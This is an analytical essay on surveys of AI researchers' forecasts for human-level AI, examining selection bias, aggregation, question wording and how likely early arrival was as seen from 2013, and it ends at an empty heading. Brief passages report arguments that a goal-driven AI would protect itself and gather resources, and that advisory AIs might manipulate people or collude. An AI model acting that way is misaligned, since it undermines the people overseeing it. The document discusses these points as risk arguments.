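A fifteen-year research programme begun at the time of the Oxford poll would have finished two years before the year by which that poll's respondents put the chance of general AI at 10%. It would have finished one to four years after the corresponding dates from the AGI-09 survey and Kruel's interviews. The Oxford poll asked about a machine that also had to match people in common sense and social skills, so its later dates do not show that its respondents were more cautious.

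### Enthusiasm or expertise

AI Impacts suspects that people at AGI conferences are "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. Selection can have a strong effect even if everyone is honest and competent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers expect human-level AI within thirty years, and that half of those 100 go to work on general AI, compared with one in fifty of the other 900. The field of general AI then has 68 members, and 50 of them, or 74%, expect human-level AI within thirty years, compared with 10% of all researchers, even though joining the field changed nobody's forecast. These numbers are invented, but some selection of this kind is likely because most people would rather not spend a career on something they expect to happen after their death.

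Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told Kruel in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. According to TIME, he had made that prediction more than two decades ago, years before the interview. He also told the magazine that he used to raise the subject to see how people reacted, because many found such talk "completely bonkers". A circle that forms this way will keep people who are comfortable with early dates. But his remark also suggests an opposite bias, since a mainstream researcher who named an early date risked looking foolish.

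Goertzel and colleagues defended their respondents as the experts most involved in general AI. Only a fraction of AI research dealt with the subject, and a specialist in scheduling or computer vision might never have considered what a general system would need. The Oxford respondents rated their own previous thinking about it close to "minor research focus / sustained study". They could also be cautious about AI projects. A month before IBM's Watson beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, their median estimate of its chance of winning was 64.5%. Still, a forecast about a quiz a month away is little evidence of how well they could forecast 2028, and nobody at either conference had been able to test their judgement by building a general AI.

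Researchers who knew AI well also did not necessarily know its risks well. One reader of Kruel's second set of interviews complained that, apart from Nilsson, the researchers did not appear to know the most serious argument for danger, that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. If that reader was right, Bentley's confidence is better evidence about how far AI had come than about what a capable system would do.

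A funder in 2012 could not tell how much enthusiasm had influenced the early dates given for a 10% chance, but could still use them. If a funder thought the AGI-09 answers were equally likely to be informed or worthless, and put the chance within twenty years at 28% if they were informed and 2% if they were worthless, the average would be 15%. To get below 5%, the funder would have to be almost 90% sure that the answers were worthless, which would take more than a suspicion of bias. Asking researchers on general AI and other AI researchers the same question in the same words would provide better evidence. Müller and Bostrom did this in 2012 and 2013, with participants in AGI conferences as a separate group.

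## The Müller and Bostrom poll of 2012–2013

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to enthusiasts for general AI and three other groups of experts. If enthusiasm explained the early dates from AGI-09 and Kruel's interviews, the enthusiasts in this poll should have given much earlier 10% years than everyone else. Their median 10% year was 2022, compared with 2024 for the most cited authors in the field. The median 50% years for these two groups were 2040 and 2050. Enthusiasm therefore seems to have affected the 50% year more than the 10% year, although only 29 of the 100 most cited authors answered.

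### Who answered

The PT-AI group consisted of the 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki. They received the questionnaire more than a year after the conference. Most were theorists, and many doubted that AI would progress easily. The AGI group consisted of 111 people from two Oxford conferences in December 2012, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The EETN group consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. For the TOP100 group, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 most cited AI authors from Microsoft Academic Search and replaced those who had died. These researchers were older than the average academic and worked mostly on technical AI, and many were in the United States.

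Everyone received a personal link and up to two reminders, except the Greek researchers, whom Müller and Bostrom could reach only through a mailing list.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | |

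More than two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom ran. The combined figures, which Bostrom cites in *Superintelligence* (2014), mostly reflect those attendees' views. Anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted in both, so there were probably fewer than 170 respondents.

In a review of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy first published in October 2015, Muehlhauser argued for looking at TOP100 alone. He wrote that the respondents in most other surveys were mainly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been chosen by any objective criterion. He thought only TOP100 avoided all three problems. However, the group is very small, and seven out of ten people in it did not reply.

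Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, so that respondents would first think about what it would take. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (48%), while 40% chose artificial neural networks, 36% chose large datasets, and a third chose still-unknown methods. Their choice of approach had no relevant correlation with their dates, so the early answers did not come from believers in one technique. However, 18%, or about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two people later ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI. Either many of the thirty left the dates blank, or they did not mean their first answer.

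Several respondents found the definition of HLMI too loose, as their remarks in *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the PT-AI conference website show. One thought that machines might already have reached the target, depending on how one divides work into professions. Another thought that a bundle of specialised programs could do most jobs without being generally intelligent. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that the professions would have changed completely by then, and said he could offer little beyond "mere guessing". If some respondents had specialised programs in mind when they gave early years for a 10% chance of HLMI, their answers are weaker evidence of early danger than they seem, because such programs might replace many workers without being able to pursue aims of their own.

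### The dates

All the dates assume that no major disruption holds science back. Each cell of the table gives the median and then the mean.

| Group | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 / 2043 | 2048 / 2092 | 2080 / 2247 |
| AGI | 2022 / 2033 | 2040 / 2073 | 2065 / 2130 |
| EETN | 2020 / 2033 | 2050 / 2097 | 2093 / 2292 |
| TOP100 | 2024 / 2034 | 2050 / 2072 | 2070 / 2168 |
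| All | 2022 / 2036 | 2040 / 2081 | 2075 / 2183 |
| Answered "never" (all groups) | 2 (1.2%) | 7 (4.1%) | 28 (16.5%) |

The four groups' median 10% years span four years, and the earliest came from the Greek researchers, not the AGI group. The median 50% years span ten years, and the median 90% years span 28. Rounding and self-selection may each explain some of the agreement on early dates. In every group, people who think the subject silly are less likely to reply, so respondents from different groups may be more alike than the groups themselves. Sam Freed of Sussex acknowledged another kind of selection, writing that he would not be working on human-like AI if he were not "strongly optimistic".

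Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages. This hardly affects the 10% year, for which only two people said "never", but it does affect the 90% year, for which 28 did. If they had counted those 28 as very late answers, the median would have moved to about the 60th percentile of the years given, which is presumably later than 2075. But "never" for the 90% year only means that the respondent did not think HLMI 90% likely by any date. At least 21 of the 28 did not answer "never" for a 50% chance.

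Mark Bishop answered "never" throughout. He ruled out a single machine that could master most professions, because he thought this would take a kind of overall understanding that no algorithm could have. But he allowed that machines might match or exceed people in narrow professional domains, such as piloting military drones, so his answer offered little reassurance to a funder worried about weapons.

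Readers who look up the poll today may find different numbers for the most cited authors (TOP100). AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all groups combined, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The same page puts PT-AI's response rate at 43%, but 43 is the number of people who answered. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of online notes on Bostrom's book, already had the wrong TOP100 figures in 2014. The paper also appeared on a preprint server in 2025, but it reports only the original poll.

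Müller and Bostrom discussed the poll with a conference audience in Oxford in 2013 and published a short version in 2014. A donor who wasn't in touch with them would therefore not have had the numbers until 2014.

### The chance of arrival by 2033

A straight line between the median 10% and 50% years gives a rough probability of arrival within twenty years of the poll:

P(arrival by 2033) ≈ 10% + 40% × (2033 − y10) / (y50 − y10),

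where y10 and y50 are the two years. For TOP100 this is 10% + 40% × 9/26, or about 24%. For all groups together it is 10% + 40% × 11/18, or about 34%. The same calculation gives 26% for PT-AI, 27% for EETN and 34% for AGI. Anyone who used the mistaken figures from AI Impacts would get 34% for the most cited authors too, and would overstate their near-term probability by ten percentage points.

Using a straight line means assuming that arrival is equally likely in every year between 2024 and 2050. In the TOP100 medians, the chance per year appears to rise, from about 0.9 percentage points before 2024 to 1.5 between 2024 and 2050 and 2 between 2050 and 2070. If the yearly chance never falls before 2050, the probability by 2033 is between 18% and 24%. The lower limit comes from continuing at the pre-2024 pace for nine more years.

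The means give a much lower probability. The mean 10% year for TOP100 is 2034, so the probability by 2033 is just under 10%.

The gap exists because a few very late answers raise the mean but hardly move the median. If one of the 29 authors changed their 10% year from 2150 to 2500, the mean would rise by twelve years. Yet both answers imply nearly the same very low probability that HLMI will arrive by 2033, so the difference between them should not matter to a funder interested in early arrival.

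The medians avoid this problem, but they do not give a pooled forecast either. A curve through the medians uses the middle answer at each probability level, which may come from different experts at 10% and at 50%, and it does not show how far the other answers are from the middle. Suppose that five experts put the chance of arrival by 2033 at 2%, 5%, 24%, 30% and 35%. Their median is 24% and their average is 19%. If they give 20%, 22%, 24%, 80% and 95%, the median is still 24% but the average is 48%. A funder who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right needs the average.

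Statisticians have not settled which method works best. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* favours medians over averaged probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. People who attend the same conferences are hardly independent, and nobody knew how well calibrated they were about HLMI. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, warn that averaging probabilities can spread the forecast too widely. Müller and Bostrom averaged the years instead for their means, but *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* found that such averages failed a standard test of accuracy in 28 of 49 studies of expert judgement. This is another reason to give little weight to the figure of just under 10%.

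Averaging the probabilities would require the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom promised to post the anonymised raw data on the conference's website, and Muehlhauser's 2015 review linked to data for TOP100. By October 2026, the PT-AI results page contained only a reference to the paper.

### A minimum without interpolation

Even without the individual answers, the medians put limits on the average probability. Half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 10% chance by 2024, and nobody can give less than zero, so the average for that year was at least 5%. It was at most 55%, which would be the average if half the group said 10% and the rest said 100%.

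The lower limit also holds under the worst assumption about the 71 authors who did not answer. Fifteen of the 29 respondents gave at least 10%. If the other 14 and all 71 non-respondents put the chance at zero, the average for the hundred would be 15 × 10% / 100 = 1.5%. (It would be slightly less if one of the two people who ticked "never" for a 10% chance belonged to this group.) The same calculation for all four groups also gives 1.5%, for the year 2022.

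The median has no such limit. If all 71 nonrespondents would have named later dates than the 29 respondents, the median for the hundred would be later than any date given. A funder who distrusted the response rate could therefore reject 2024 as the year by which the typical leading AI scientist saw a 10% chance of arrival, but could not put the average chance by 2024 much below 1.5% without also doubting the respondents' estimates.

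More detail about the answers raises the limit. Let s10, s50 and s90 be the shares of respondents who give at least a 10%, 50% and 90% chance by some date. Then

average ≥ 10% × s10 + 40% × s50 + 40% × s90,

because everyone who reaches 10% contributes at least ten points, everyone who reaches 50% contributes at least forty more, and everyone who reaches 90% another forty.

Müller and Bostrom printed a graph of these shares for all groups combined. Readers argued about it in *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, a forum thread on a magazine's review of Bostrom's book. The reviewer had written that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level machine intelligence within ten years. One reader assumed he had confused a share of people with a probability. Another checked the graph and found that the reviewer was roughly right, perhaps by accident. About one respondent in ten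 gave a 50% chance by around 2020, and about one in ten gave a 90% chance by around 2030. Including the half who gave at least 10%, the average probability for 2030 is at least 5% + 4% + 4% = 13%. If everyone who did not answer meant zero, this minimum would be about 4%.

All these limits take the answers at face value. An expert may write 10% only to say that something is unlikely but possible, and might have given a different number if the question had been worded differently.

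### The people who refused

The invitation asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused. He told Müller and Bostrom that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided" and that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. He could have ticked "never" three times, as Bishop did, but because he refused, the results leave out one of the field's best-known sceptics.

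Tom Ziemke did answer, but he thought most of the questions made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. The list of research approaches had no option for someone who merely doubted that HLMI would ever be achieved, and later questions required non-believers to assume that it had been. Bishop also suspected the sample was too optimistic, unless it came from a broad range of engineers who worked on AI.

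To find out what the non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 11 at random from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal e-mail to reply. One from PT-AI and two from TOP100 did. Müller and Bostrom report only how far the new answers lay from each group's mean and median, but the years can be calculated from those differences. The two TOP100 respondents gave, on average, a 10% year of 2015, a 50% year of 2025 and a 90% year of 2030. The PT-AI respondent gave a 10% year of 2031 and a 90% year in the 2240s.

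Müller and Bostrom found no support here for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they said the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The check is even weaker than its size suggests, because 25 of the 28 people refused or ignored a second request, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire had good reason to do so. The two TOP100 authors do show that an expert could stay silent for reasons other than scepticism.

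### Superintelligence and its impact

Müller and Bostrom then asked all respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival and within thirty. They also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. The table gives medians for superintelligence and means for the impact.

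| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Impact extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
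| All | 10% | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The groups differ far more on these questions than on the 10% year. The AGI participants gave an existential catastrophe three times the probability that the TOP100 authors did, and they were nearly twice as confident of superintelligence within thirty years. A funder who used the combined 18% rather than TOP100's 8% would have more than doubled the estimated risk, mostly because of answers from people at two conferences. The paper's summary says that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That is the combined sample's figure of 31%, while the TOP100 figure is 21%.

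The answers on superintelligence also affect how urgent the early dates were. If the danger comes only from superintelligence, the arrival of HLMI need not be the deadline. TOP100's typical answers were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. If the speed of that transition doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance of HLMI by 2024 followed by superintelligence within two years is only 0.5%. But the two may well be related, since someone who expects fast progress before HLMI may expect it afterwards too. A machine that can do most human jobs might also do great harm without being superintelligent.

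The press misreported the 18%. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), an article from a computer security company, reported an average probability as a share of experts. An average of 18% could mean that every expert gives 18%, or that a few are nearly certain and the rest dismiss the idea.

Dafoe and Russell report in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave a bad or extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 15%, a figure that does not appear in Müller and Bostrom's paper. Concern was therefore fairly common among the most cited authors who answered, although "on balance bad" could include mass unemployment, which research on controlling machines would not prevent.

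The impact question also didn't specify when HLMI would arrive or how much safety research to assume, although a funder most needed to know how the impact depended on these. Respondents had to average over a machine that arrives in 2020, when few people have prepared, and one that arrives in 2150. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, complained that respondents could not tell what to compare the impact with, and that the questions "invite us not to think carefully".

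In their comments, two prominent researchers disagreed about whether anyone would build a dangerous machine. Tom Dietterich saw no obvious incentive to create HLMI with broad freedom to act. He could imagine machines that drew on all the world's information to advise people but had very limited permission to act themselves. Such machines might still act by manipulating people, but he thought this would require several machines with different owners to collude, which he doubted would happen. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote that it was time for his field "to grow up". He expected economic and military pressure to speed up already rapid progress, and he thought AI would be harder to manage than engineered organisms because intelligence has so many uses.

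Russell's remark is more useful to a funder than most of the averages, because it gives a reason for concern that others can examine. But not everyone who commented on PT-AI's page shared his concern. Stephen Muggleton attributed the fear of AI largely to the sale of books and films, and said that humanity needed all the intelligence it could engineer for its other long-term problems. The roboticist Wolfram Burgard had no fears about AI.

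### What Müller and Bostrom concluded

Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perceptions, not obtain well-founded predictions, and advised taking the results "with some grains of salt". They still thought the results were reason enough to research the impact of superintelligence "before it is too late".

They also offered a more modest argument. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so people should investigate. This hardly depends on a poll, and it is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the subject, but it does not help a funder decide how much to spend or when. Much the same argument applies to other technologies whose effects nobody understands. Dates and probabilities help to rank such worries, but only if the survey's numbers are reasonably reliable.

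In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the medians put too little probability on late dates, and that a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low. Benjamin Kuipers, who responded to the poll, suggested that AI might run into an unexpected obstacle, as mathematics had. In 1900 it seemed plausible that mathematicians could reduce all of mathematics to mechanical rules, but by 1935 it no longer did, because of what Gödel had found.

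Correcting for this lowers the near-term probability only modestly. Suppose that Bostrom would have put 25% on dates after 2070, where the typical TOP100 author put 10%, and that the extra 15 points come proportionally from all earlier dates. Every earlier probability then shrinks by a sixth, so the chance by 2024 falls from 10% to about 8%, and the chance by 2033 from 24% to about 20%. Bostrom did not dismiss early arrival either. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes Bostrom's summary of expert opinion, in which HLMI had a "non-trivial chance" of arriving considerably sooner than mid-century, or much later.

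Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the TOP100 results in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, December 2014). He said he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted more research anyway, because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades. If it took forty years, a programme begun in 2013 would finish in 2053, three years after 2050, the median year by which the most cited authors gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving.

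## How far the experts' numbers could be trusted

A sceptical donor in 2013 could have objected that the experts in all these polls were guessing when they named a year by which human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving. Nobody had built such a machine, the donor could say, so nobody could have learned to predict when one would arrive. There is good evidence that the experts knew little, but it is much less clear that early arrival was therefore too unlikely to matter.

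### Ninety-five old predictions

The fullest study of the experts' record available to such a donor was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

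Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median date if the source reported a group. If someone had dated only a partial AI, or only a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. Some cases required judgement. "Within thirty years" could be read as a range, which gives fifteen years, or as an end date, which gives thirty. He also scored his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, counting it as a non-expert's, though he admitted in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by it.

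AI Impacts (2015) scored the same collection differently. If someone said human-level AI would not exist in 2050, AI Impacts recorded only that they thought it unlikely by then, because they might also think it unlikely by 2065. Both methods can mislead, and neither can recover the year by which someone saw a 10% chance of human-level AI if their statement didn't include it.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and both looked much like a graph of 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. But they rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of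 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when it breaks into parts and above all when feedback comes quickly. An expert who predicts AI by 2040 gets no feedback for decades. They also distinguished work that needs only effort, which project managers predict fairly well, from work that needs new ideas. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, even though they knew exactly what they had to prove. AI was harder still to predict because nobody could list the ideas it lacked.

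The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which rules out a fifty-year forecast made in 1990, so short forecasts were bound to be common among the 15 failures, whatever the forecasters knew. Until a technology arrives, every prediction of it that has come due has failed, even if the technology arrives the following year.

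Most of the polls also don't fit the pattern of naming a date about twenty years away. The median 50% year was 31 years ahead at AGI-09, 39 in the Oxford poll and 37 for Müller and Bostrom's TOP100. Only Kruel's interviewees, at 23 or 24 years, fit the pattern.

### A mislabelled column

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data recorded how each prediction was reached, not whether the person making it was an expert. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. That label was applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they gave reasons for a particular prediction.

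Armstrong then redid the count with AI Impacts' grouping of the forecasters, using predictions made since 2000.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ after all, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't show that any group was right, since self-selection could explain it as easily as knowledge could. The collection is also narrower than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or Kruel's interviewees.

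Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but kept the conclusion that experts predict AI badly. He pointed out that the experts disagreed widely, that many past predictions had failed, and that the error did not affect research on the psychology of expertise. His argument seems fair, although the failed predictions count for less than he suggests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the mistaken finding.

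### Answers off the top of the head

Muehlhauser suggests how people with no idea when AI will arrive might still give plausible-looking dates. With no clear path to the machine, anything sooner than 10 years feels unreasonable, and anything beyond 50 feels overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind. They therefore name something between 10 and 50 years, and keep doing so as time passes. This would make the median forecast recede by about a year per calendar year, as it seemed to do in the data he had.

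His conversations with forecasters support the same conclusion. He sometimes changed someone's mind about a reason for their date, such as how to allow for AI's small past budgets, but they rarely changed the date, which suggests they hadn't based it on those reasons.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) made a similar complaint on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which he led. He thought TOP100 was the most useful survey available, but believed respondents were giving "essentially off-the-cuff responses", without having built models or split the question into parts that someone could investigate.

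Karnofsky concluded that the surveys had serious sources of error in both directions. The dates could be too early because enthusiasts might be more willing to answer, and because researchers might underestimate the difficulties in fields they didn't know. They could be too late because people who extrapolated from past progress might have missed how fast money and talent were entering AI, and because a problem that looked hopeless to one specialist might be solved with another's method. If a few general methods were enough, a survey would also give the people working on them no more weight than anyone else. These errors are a reason to distrust 2024 as the date for a 10% chance, but not a reason to replace it with 2060.

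### One question, several wordings

The best evidence that experts lack settled forecasts comes from later surveys, which donors in 2013 could not have seen. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should nearly agree, but they differed by decades. The gap persisted in Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

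| Survey | All tasks: 10% year | All tasks: 50% year | All occupations: 10% year | All occupations: 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | not given | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2016 figures are in years from the survey date, and Grace and colleagues later gave the last of them as 2136. In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarises their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

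Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then name a job likely to be among the last to go, which probably made them think of hard cases. In 2023, an extrapolation from past progress, like Hanson's, put human-level performance 19 years away, while the direct questions gave 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations.

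Respondents' answers also depended more on where they had studied than on their standing in the field. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations predicted the answer. If experience taught people when AI would come, we would expect experienced researchers to give different answers from the rest.

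For the older polls, it matters more which number the question fixes. Müller and Bostrom fixed the probability and asked for a year, as the other surveys with 10% years had done. Fixing the year and asking for a probability produces later forecasts. In 2023 the 50% year for all tasks was 17 years ahead with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. Psychologists who study forecasting usually fix the years, but nobody has established which method is more accurate.

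Adamczewski published the unprocessed answers, which show how much the form of the question affects estimates of early arrival. Among respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, the median answer was in 20 years. Among those asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. If Müller and Bostrom's question inflated the chance of early arrival by as much, correcting the TOP100 figure of 24% by 2033 would still leave a chance of about 12% if one scales the odds, or 14% if one scales the probability.

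The question wording that produced the lowest probabilities of early arrival asked about all occupations and specified fixed years. With that wording, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 0% chance within ten years and a 2% chance within 20. The mean for 20 years, which is more useful to a funder, was 12.3% because a minority gave much higher probabilities. The 2023 figures cannot show what experts thought in 2013, because AI changed a good deal in between. The 2016 survey is closer in time, and its average forecast for all occupations reached 10% at exactly 20 years.

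A respondent might also write a small percentage and mean something far smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods (October 2025) discusses an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering as "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of human extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace, who wrote the FAQ, replies that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of only one such result.

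Her reply works less well for the polls before 2015. The questioner supplied the 10% and respondents could only choose a year to go with it, so they couldn't answer 0% or 1%.

In later surveys, the forecast time until AI could do all tasks fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. It should have stayed the same if researchers were simply naming a comfortable number of years, as Muehlhauser suggested. Something other than habit changed their answers, though it may have been excitement about ChatGPT as much as knowledge.

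### Two points instead of a median

In his 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski argues against reducing such forecasts to the year when the chance reaches 50%. He combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, partly because people who cite the survey tend to choose one or the other. Of seven papers he found that quoted either result, six gave only the dates for tasks, which are earlier. He recommends reporting two points of the combined forecast, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

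This improves on a median, but the first point comes too late for a funder concerned with early arrival. In his shortest version, full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, and a hurried reader could miss the 20% chance that it comes sooner. The year by which the probability reaches 5% or 10% would be more useful to such a reader, although wording affects that estimate too.

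The result also depends on how one combines the experts' probabilities. Adamczewski uses the median but reports very low confidence that it is better than the mean. With the mean, Grace and colleagues' forecast reaches a 20% probability by 2031 for tasks and by 2051 for occupations.

He also reports how far the experts disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1%, and a quarter gave more than 60%. Half gave 20% or more, so the average cannot be much below 20%. Even in 2023, then, a quarter of the experts agreed with the sceptic who gives early arrival less than 1%. But a funder who adopts that figure has to explain why this quarter is right and the quarter above 60% is wrong.

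### What ignorance implies

If the sceptic is right and the surveys contain no information, the donor is left with the probability of early arrival he or she would have assigned without them, which is not zero. Estimating that probability requires a forecast that uses hardly any knowledge of AI.

The most careful attempt is *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Tom Davidson wrote in 2021 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He treats each year of research as one try at building general AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that every try has the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The method generalises a rule that Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, so a donor in 2013 could have used it.

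In a simple version, the forecaster chooses a chance of 1/N for the first year. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

If research began in 1956, 57 years had passed without success by the start of 2013. The formula then gives a probability of 20/(N + 76) for the following 20 years.

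| Chance assumed for the first year, 1956 | Chance of arrival from 2013 to 2032 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Laplace's own rule is absurd here because it implies even odds of success in 1956. The other rows are easier to defend. Davidson's central estimates from 2021, as quoted in Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. They imply a much later arrival than the surveys did, but the near-term probability is still not negligible. However, the results depend heavily on the probability assumed for the first year, which can't be derived from ignorance alone.

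A sceptic can get a lower figure by allowing that general AI may be impossible. In a discussion of his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson describes someone who starts with a 20% belief that general AI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. By 2020 the long run of failures has raised that belief to 92%, and the chance of success by 2036 is 1.6%.

But most of this effect arises because Laplace's rule gives an absurdly high chance of success in the first year, so the lack of early success looks like strong evidence that AI is impossible. If the first-year chance had been 1 in 100 instead, the same 20% belief in impossibility would have risen only to about 28% by 2013, and the chance of success in the following 20 years would have been about 8%.

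Distrust of experts can also be a reason to widen their forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala drew this conclusion, calling for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline, but they did not recommend later dates. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh again found experts overconfident and asked for more uncertainty.

The effect of widening a forecast on the chance of early arrival depends on what happens to the forecast's middle. TOP100's median 10% year was 11 years ahead and its median 50% year was 37 years ahead, a ratio of about 3.4. The table below assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years. The second column keeps the ratio at 3.4, and the third squares it to about 11, which doubles the spread on that scale.

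| 50% year, counted from 2013 | Chance within 20 years, TOP100's spread | Chance within 20 years, double the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 37 years | 26% | 37% |
| 100 years | 4% | 20% |
| 200 years | 0.8% | 11% |

For a given median, more uncertainty makes early arrival more likely. Even a forecaster who moves the median to 2213 still gives an 11% chance of arrival within 20 years if they are very unsure. The chance falls below 1% only in the forecast that is both late and fairly confident, and the sceptic says nobody should be confident.

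Muehlhauser wrote that people knew "very little" about the timing, and his own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. If that 70% is spread evenly over the years, about 6% falls between 10 and 20 years ahead. If each doubling of the time (10 to 20 years, 20 to 40, and so on) gets an equal share, about 20% does.

### What a figure below 1% requires

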